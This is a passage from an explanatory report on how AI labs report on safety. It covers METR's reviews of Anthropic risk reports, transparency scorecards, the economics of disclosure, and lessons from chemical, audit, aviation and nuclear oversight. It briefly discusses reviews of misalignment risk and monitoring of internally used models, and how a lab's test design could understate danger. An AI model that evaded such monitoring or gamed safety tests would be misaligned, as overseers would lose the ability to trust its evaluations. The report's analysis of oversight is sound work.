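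METR rated its remaining complaints about the survey as minor. The sample was small, at sixteen people. Staff read in the form's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed the next level of protection, and they saw a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could nudge people towards lower estimates. The follow-up could have the same effect, because Anthropic messaged only employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and such an answer may be harder to defend in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

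These weaknesses matter more because the answers were close to the threshold. Almost a third of the sample first gave an answer that didn't fit the conclusion. If all 16 people had chosen "less than 1%" without prompting, the wording of a heading would hardly matter.

### Right answer, weak evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and by the time it finished its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately supplied more material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence. With only the report, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion and might have rated some of the issues critical.

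Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Months of harmless public use can show that a release was safe, but a lab can't use them to justify the release in advance. At the time, Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger by its usual methods and "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees". He also thought every other lab's system was worse.

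METR wrote two versions of its review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. Anthropic had a right to veto publication, which a later section discusses. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It also makes a minor complaint that Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements in scaffolding. METR omitted both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them. METR recommends that people read the original. Someone who reads only the updated version will see that METR "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and will find what had been wrong only in a footnote and an appendix.

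It isn't clear whether Anthropic ever made the corrections. There are none in its policy log, which runs to late May 2026, but that log is for changes to the policy, so Anthropic could have edited the report without adding an entry.

The same question came up again with the August report, which covered stronger models. By then Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research, and METR had far more access to internal data than before. METR's verdict was again mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of these reports should therefore ask separately whether the models are safe for now and whether the lab has reached a point at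 which it promised to act.

### Scoring the companies

METR took more than seven weeks, from early March to late April, to review those five pages. Few people can read every lab's reports that closely, so some researchers score many companies against the same list of questions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies usually published the results of tests for abilities and risks, but they did less to explain their methods, involve third parties and make the results reproducible, which outsiders would need to check those results. The researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body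 for large AI developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used a detailed scoring rubric to assess whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments made in 2023, based on what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

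A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. The company's actual security may be excellent or very poor. The study does show that 11 companies made a public promise and then gave the public no way to see whether they had kept it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, relies more on expert judgement in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts gave eight companies letter grades based on public documents and some companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI came top with a C+. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which includes having a credible plan for keeping control of AI more capable than people. Experts can mark down a plan that is public but poor, which isn't possible with a count of disclosures. But their grades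 depend more on their own views about which risks matter, and most of the facts still come from the companies.

All three exercises are useful for comparing what companies are willing to disclose, but much less useful for judging how safe the companies are. A lab that published thorough evidence of a dangerous model could outscore a careful lab that published little. Before August 2026, no scorer would have had grounds to mark Anthropic down for the missing filters, because only people working for Anthropic or its contractors could have known about them.

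### Late reports and models that stay in-house

The best-known late report is Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google let the public use the model from 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its name for a system card, until 16 April. Critics complained that the card had little detail about safety tests. Google had described the first release as experimental, and it considered a card due only once a model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The dispute is about what counts as a release. Google's definition is hard to defend if the purpose of a card is to inform people about a model they can already use, because an "experimental" label doesn't reduce what the model can do.

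Anthropic's documents from 2026 show that publishing a safety report promptly can let mistakes through. Anthropic dated the card for Claude Mythos Preview 7 April and issued corrections the next day. According to the change log in its *System Card* (2026), it had attributed a quotation to the wrong model, and it had to update some findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. Such mistakes are acceptable in exchange for timely information, provided that the lab lists its corrections openly, as Anthropic did.

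Risk reports come out later by design. The August report describes the situation as of 15 July. Mowshowitz thought this gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Outside reviews take longer still. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review of the automated research section followed on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

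A bigger gap concerns models that a lab uses internally. A system card accompanies a release, so a lab can use a model for some time before the public reads anything about it, and a model that is never released may never get a card. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other leading models. Risk reports partly fill the gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on unreleased models, the review before internal use, and the monitoring of that use. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, who shares one of Mowshowitz's concerns, but this is not an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

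The public learned from this report about "Model 2", which Anthropic uses in-house and has no plans to release. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It scored 62.8% on a measure of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, a lead that Mowshowitz reads as about a month of progress. He suspects this understates the model, and suggests Anthropic may have built it for specialised internal work or may consider it too dangerous to release.

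Outsiders can't test any of these explanations, because they can't use the model. METR's own tests and months of uneventful public use persuaded it about Opus 4.6, but both were possible only because the model was on sale. There will be no similar evidence about a model like Model 2 unless the lab gives an assessor access. Some labs have begun to do so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they use internally.

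## Why might a lab under-report even when it does not lie?

A lab can leave a bad result out of a system card, or never run the test that would have produced it, without stating anything false. Whether the lab gains from this depends on how readers interpret the omission. Economists have studied the same question for companies that know more about their products than buyers do, and their first answer was optimistic.

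### Silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a seller with private information will reveal all of it. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable, so he gains nothing by withholding it.

Suppose there are five labs whose safety quality runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each lab knows its own quality and can prove it without effort or expense, while the public knows only that there is one lab at each level. If every lab stays silent, the public rates each of them at the average, 3. Lab 5 publishes to get a higher rating. The public then knows that the silent labs are 1 to 4 and rates them at 2.5. Lab 4 publishes, which brings the average of the rest down to 2. Lab 3 publishes, the average falls to 1.5, and lab 2 publishes.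 Only lab 1 is left, so the public can infer its quality even if it stays silent.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, governments would hardly need to require safety reports. But it depends on whether the public knows that each lab has the information, whether labs can prove what they report easily and convincingly, and whether readers are suspicious enough when a lab stays silent.

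Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dealt with the first of these conditions. He asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Investors often can't tell whether a manager has such information, which makes it easier to withhold.

Suppose there are now ten labs, two at each quality level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested its own safety. The tested labs at levels 3, 4 and 5 publish their results, and the other seven labs are silent. Five of those have nothing to publish because they are untested, and their average quality is 3. The other two are the tested labs at levels 1 and 2. The public can't tell which silent labs have tested, so it rates all seven at their average, about 2.6. Both labs with bad results therefore get a better rating by staying silent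 than by publishing. Similarly, a reader who finds no sabotage test in a system card can't tell whether the lab skipped the test or withheld a bad result.

Safety is also often hard to prove. If lab 5 can only assert that it is safe, lab 2 could assert the same, so readers discount both claims and lab 5 has less reason to publish. Some proof is dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of a lab's defences would help a thief. A lab with excellent security might therefore stay silent, so the logic of unravelling does not show that the 11 companies that gave no public evidence of protecting their model weights all have poor security.

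A firm may also not know what its audience wants, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018). For instance, a high score for hacking ability might attract customers who need a security tool but alarm a regulator.

Readers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players predicted this fairly accurately. Regulators and specialist journalists are probably warier than people playing a simple game, but they get little feedback about AI safety reports because they seldom find out later what a lab left out.

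According to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which buyers know less than sellers, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete in practice. Sellers delay or bury unfavourable information, or make it hard to understand. Makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition labels voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't until the law requires it. AI companies can curate voluntary model cards and benchmark results in the same way, according to the study. This is evidence that labs have the opportunity to under-report, but it doesn't show how often they do.

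### When does it pay to report?

Safety incidents raise a slightly different problem, because a lab that admits to one may face a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled law enforcement in which people can report their own offences. In that setting, a firm that cares only about money reports an incident if reporting costs less than the penalty for being found out multiplied by the chance of being found out.

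Suppose a lab that withholds a safety problem has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay $50 million (both numbers are invented). Staying silent costs it $5 million on average, so reporting is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If journalists or inspectors raise the chance of being caught to 40%, reporting is worthwhile at any cost below $20 million.

Reporting can expose a lab to fines and other risks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities, lists several reasons why companies might not tell a government what their tests found. They worry that officials will leak trade secrets or damaging results. They could also get into legal trouble for the test itself, since the surest way to confirm that a model can design an illegal drug is to make the drug.

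A regulator can make reporting cheaper by lowering the penalty for labs that come forward. In the first example, it could charge them slightly less than $5 million. A lab would expect to pay about the same as before, so it would have nearly as much reason to avoid the incident. Kaplow and Shavell point out two advantages of this system: the authorities don't have to spend money catching people who report themselves, and those people face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

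The model predicts that labs will disclose least about what happens inside them, where outsiders are least likely to find out. Anthropic's disclosure of its missing bioweapon filters doesn't fit this prediction very well. Perhaps the company thought one of the many contractors involved would eventually notice, or it valued a reputation for candour, or its staff simply thought they ought to tell people. The model describes the pressure on a lab to stay silent, which people sometimes resist.

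### The advantage of not looking

A lab doesn't have to decide whether to report an incident it never discovers. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this problem for companies in general in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters some misconduct, which saves a company money, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that still happens. US investigators, for example, used the securities firm Princeton Newport's own documents and taped phone calls as evidence against it.

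Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a numerical example. Without monitoring, a firm has five cases of misconduct, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three cases occur, but the chance of detecting each rises to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it chooses not to monitor.

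The table takes their example and adds invented amounts, with monitoring costing $2 million.

| Penalty rule | Expected cost if the firm doesn't monitor | Expected cost if it does | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for each detected case | $10 million | $17 million | No |
| $100 million for each detected case | $100 million | $152 million | No |
| $10 million, halved for cases the firm reports | $10 million | $9.5 million | Yes, narrowly |
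| $10 million, waived if the firm monitors properly | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $20 million, halved if the firm monitors properly | $20 million | $17 million | Yes |

(The third row assumes that a firm with monitoring reports every case that would otherwise come to light.)

Raising a flat fine makes matters worse here, because it increases the extra liability that a firm takes on by monitoring. A large enough discount for reporting can reverse the incentive. A penalty for failing to monitor works too, but if a firm that monitors pays nothing, it has little reason to prevent the remaining incidents or to cut back on the activity that causes them. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a combination like the one in the last row, in which penalties are high and a firm that does its duty still pays part of them.

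Under a flat fine, some firms find monitoring worthwhile but tend to do too little of it. In another of the pair's examples, monitoring reduces five cases to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. Suppose each case does $10 million of harm and brings a $30 million fine if detected. Monitoring would prevent $30 million of harm but reduce the firm's expected fines by only $10 million. If monitoring cost $20 million, the firm would refuse to pay for it even though society would gain.

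If a rule rewards proper monitoring, someone has to decide what counts as proper. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to find this hardest when each firm needs its own methods and when the work depends on human effort rather than equipment. Both conditions apply to AI labs. An inspector could fairly easily check whether monitoring software ran on every training job, but would find it harder to judge whether the people who read the alerts took them seriously.

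A regulator also can't shield a lab from the bad publicity that reporting brings. Imagine that one lab has 100 incidents in a year and notices 10, while another has 40 and notices 30. If both report everything they know, the second lab looks three times as bad, although it had fewer than half as many incidents. Readers therefore can't use counts of reported incidents, like the 80 that California attributes to OpenAI, to rank labs unless they also know how hard each lab looked.

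### Choices within a test

Even a lab that looks for problems and publishes every result chooses how to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much this choice can matter. They imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report his full results, but he chooses how to investigate.

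The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30 of 100 defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions with a cruder investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor has hidden nothing, and the judge knows exactly how he investigated.

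A lab could do something similar with a test that all safe models and some dangerous ones pass. The lab would have more freedom than the prosecutor, since readers of a system card often don't know the exact test conditions.

Testers also choose how many attempts a model gets and how good its tools are. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, a lab that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. A lab that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report about 65%. Both figures are correct, but the second is a better guide to what a determined criminal could do.

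The choice of threshold also matters. The ratio of 2.53 in Anthropic's bioweapons trial was under the company's threshold of 2.8 but would have been over a threshold of 2.5. This doesn't mean Anthropic chose 2.8 to get the answer it wanted, but a company that sets its own threshold has to explain its choice unusually well.

A lab can affect a test's result by deciding when to stop testing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test. If testers repeat the test up to five times and stop at the first pass, the model's chance of passing rises to about 67%. Staff may do something like this without meaning to deceive, because people naturally double-check results that look wrong and accept ones that look right. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey fits this pattern.

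A lab can also under-report through how it words a result. It can truthfully write "We found no evidence that the model can do this" whether it made determined attempts for a month or tried for one afternoon. A lab could prevent much of this under-reporting by publishing its tests, thresholds and planned number of attempts before it sees any results, as many medical researchers do with their trials. It would still need to use judgement when a model did something that nobody had planned to test.

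### Can a lab govern itself at all?

Even with better penalties and fixed test plans, the lab would still be judging itself. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that this is not governance, however well the lab does it, because governing requires one party to hold authority over another, oversee it and call it to account.

Sawaf thinks governing is more like refereeing or licensing than like driving or taking a photograph. Drivers who issue their own licences have no licences, and a football match officiated by one of the teams has no referee. This is his answer to the objection that people and machines can do many things to or for themselves, such as taking a selfie or, in a car's case, driving itself. He applies the argument even to an AI system whose internal checks catch every harmful output, because nobody independent could confirm that the checks had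 worked, and a fault that changed the system's behaviour might also change the checks.

This is a good argument about verification, because a lab can't independently verify its own claims, however much skill or effort it applies. It is weaker as an argument that self-governance is incoherent, because it treats the lab as a single party. Directors, safety staff and product managers are different people, and some of them can stop others. Sawaf describes a case in which they didn't, though he warns that it comes from a single source. OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to allow adult content, and the company went ahead. The case is evidence that internal controls can fail, which few people dispute. Controls can still reduce danger, whether or not they count as governance.

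Refereeing is a less helpful comparison than it looks. Players call their own fouls in ultimate, a team sport played with a flying disc, but this works because the opposing players saw the same incident and can contest the call.

Sawaf sets a very demanding test for alternatives, too. A framework has to deal with every AI threat, from a single harmful answer to an AI system acting on its own, and partial success counts as failure. The labs' frameworks fail, and so does the EU's AI Act, because regulators depend on what companies report to them. Such a test can't help anyone choose between imperfect arrangements. His own proposal, an outside body that checks everything passing between an AI system and its users, has not been tested empirically.

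Defenders of the labs can reply that no lab is left to itself, since its reputation, rivals, staff and the courts all constrain it. Sawaf concedes that in other industries, too, bodies that call themselves self-governing usually rely on outside authority. In the reporting model, each of these pressures makes discovery more likely or more damaging to the lab.

The checks on a lab's reporting work unevenly. Reputation works best when people notice lapses quickly. But Arlen and Kraakman observe that even a firm's employees, when they see it report some wrongdoing, may be unable to tell whether it reports everything it finds, and the public knows less than they do. Rivals can test a model that is on sale, but they can't see what happens inside another lab. Staff can, and a later section covers what happens when they speak up.

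Sawaf objects that lawsuits, subpoenas and investigative reporters expose harm too late to prevent it, often after weeks or months. This underrates deterrence, since a lab that expects a court to see its records next year has a reason to behave well now. But a court can't take more from a company than it has. A lab worth $500 billion could lose no more over a $5 trillion disaster than over a $500 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent than against ordinary negligence.

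## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Economic models can explain why a company might under-report, but finding out how much under-reporting matters requires a record of what companies did. AI labs have a short record, but older industries have tried voluntary codes, paid auditors, delegated inspection and peer review, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best measurements come from pollution control, because anyone with the right equipment can check what leaves a chimney or a drain.

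### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

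The codes told companies which activities to carry out but not what results to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted findings signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. The arrangement was much like an AI lab's safety framework.

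King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using the emissions figures that US law requires factories to report. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each facility emitted more or less than others of its size in the same line of business.

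King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. After the programme began, firms outside it cut their emissions faster than before, by about 11 more percentage points a year, while members sped up by only about 2 points. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar facilities, though this gap was no longer statistically reliable when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster than other firms, but less sure that it had slowed them down.

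They argue that membership protected poor performers. If every company can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst ones, which then have less reason to change. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the easy cuts. The programme could also have drawn attention to firms that stayed out and pushed them to improve, a benefit that comparing members with those firms would hide. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so companies can improve a great deal even when their self-regulation programme contributes little.

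King and Lenox concluded that such programmes probably need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The industry later moved some way towards this. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

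Self-regulation can work better when a regulator is watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through both when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

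The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox's call for penalties, but a company that makes a promise to escape imminent punishment may only want to be seen making it. Regular inspection gives the company a reason to keep the promise. Short and Toffel could not randomly choose which facilities made promises, so those that came forward unprompted may already have been better run. In that case, voluntary commitments would work best for the companies that need them least. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

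### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If companies can't be relied on to check themselves, they can be made to hire someone else to do it. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire certified private auditors. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

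The plant still chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the study began, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently reporting numbers for measurements they hadn't taken.

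Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
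- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. In the second year the average stayed the same, but the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random fifth of the audited sites and repeated the measurements, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen, but not where or when.

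Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants under those rules met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Old system | New system |
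|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

(A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

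The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. An auditor who distorts a report for a paying client may report accurately when someone else pays and checks the work.

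The new rules led to lower pollution as well as more accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

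The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did almost all of the cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues trace this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants that were slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and they changed little.

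The trial doesn't show which of the changes produced the results. The researchers introduced them as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately and expected some to fail alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can pick a lenient one even when a central fund pays a fixed fee. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

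The researchers found hints about the effects of two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. When engineers had recently checked their readings, auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings too. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the results.

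The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They are much surer that the old arrangement produced bad information and that a practical reform made the information better. In every third-party audit market they knew of at the time, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

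### Two ways for a check to fail

Financial auditors have to satisfy clients who can replace them. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after concealing debts and losses. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

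Brundage and colleagues use Enron to warn against auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Andersen, Enron's auditor, doesn't quite fit this description as a whole, because its worldwide revenue was around $9 billion. But Enron was one of its Houston office's biggest clients, and the partners who ran the account had their own careers to protect. Andersen's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees, but the risk of losing it did not make those partners careful enough, and the firm did not survive the scandal. An AI lab's assessor could have the same problem if one of its teams depended on a single lab for work, even if the organisation had plenty of other income.

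The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. (A later section compares bills that would apply parts of the accounting model to AI.)

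At Boeing, the problem lay with the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. It has sensible reasons, since the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could hardly hire enough people to repeat their work. Defenders of self-governance at AI labs make a similar argument.

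Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials responsible for the plane did not understand how much it had changed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need.

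Enron's auditors belonged to a separate firm and could refuse their approval, but some of them had strong reasons not to. The FAA could legally stop the 737 MAX and did not depend on Boeing for fees, but it had handed over so much of the work that it relied on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. Paying auditors from a central fund might have helped at Enron, but it would not have fixed the FAA's lack of knowledge. For that, the FAA needed more engineers of its own and direct access to Boeing's test results. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a regulator should not rely on a company's attestations, and they blame the disasters on excessive deference and commercial pressure.

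### Nuclear operators and pilots

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects every US nuclear power plant, using teams that include engineers from other operators, who know what good practice looks like and where people take shortcuts. INPO does not publish the grades it gives plants, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others.

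In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who summarise his account, list several conditions that Responsible Care lacked. There were few operators, and government regulation reduced the economic competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that ignored INPO. INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

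Rees's title refers to another condition. After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that an accident at the worst plant could close even the best one, so each had a reason to care about safety at the others. His evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because he had no comparison group of plants without INPO. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and a case study can't separate the effect of those rules from INPO's.

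Confidential reporting in aviation deals with information that a company or its staff would rather keep quiet. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That crew told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

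The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and had NASA run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. This is close to the reduced penalty for self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model, with anonymity added so that an honest report doesn't damage a pilot's reputation.

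Aviation's confidential reporting scheme can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, but it can't show how common the hazard is, because people choose whether to report. It is also only one part of a larger system. Brundage and colleagues credit aviation's strong record to several layers of protection, including advance approval of designs, compulsory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability. No one has run a trial to isolate how much confidential reports contribute. The scheme's design still shows how an industry can learn about near misses without first deciding whom to blame.

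### What carries over to AI labs

Peer review should be easier among frontier labs because there are only a handful of them. Their safety staff could learn one another's practices quickly, as nuclear engineers do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's systems. But the labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and a lab that explained a serious failure to its rivals might give them a commercial advantage and reveal the details of its research. Competition law also often limits the penalties that members of an industry can impose on one another, as King and Lenox note.

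Small numbers also make it hard to copy the Gujarat system. In the first year of that trial, 42 audit firms were available, and an auditor who lost one plant could find another. With only a few labs and a few qualified assessors, losing access to one lab could be a disaster for an assessor, and random assignment would offer little variety. An assessor also needs time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields such as financial auditing, assignments may need to last longer than a year, and this probably applies to AI too. (A later section examines proposals to pay AI assessors from a common fund.)

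Measurement is a more basic difficulty. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest AI assessors could get very different results from the same model if they set up a test differently. Basing their pay on whether their results match a back-check might then reward them for guessing what the other assessor would do.

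Some facts about a lab are much easier for a second assessor to recheck, because doing so doesn't require settling disputes about how to measure dangerous abilities. An assessor could draw a random sample of a model's traffic and see whether the safety filters had run on it, or compare the dates of tests with the dates of releases. A sample that included contractors' conversations could have exposed Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters months before the company disclosed them. Regulators could begin with back-checks of this kind while researchers work on better tests.

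AI systems also change faster than factories. An engineer who returned to a plant in Gujarat after ten days usually found the same boilers and drains, but a lab can change a model or its safeguards between the two visits. The 737 MAX shows how dangerous undetected changes can be even in a slower industry, because officials were relying on outdated information about one piece of its software. A back-check at a lab would need a preserved copy of the system the first assessor tested and a record of every later change.

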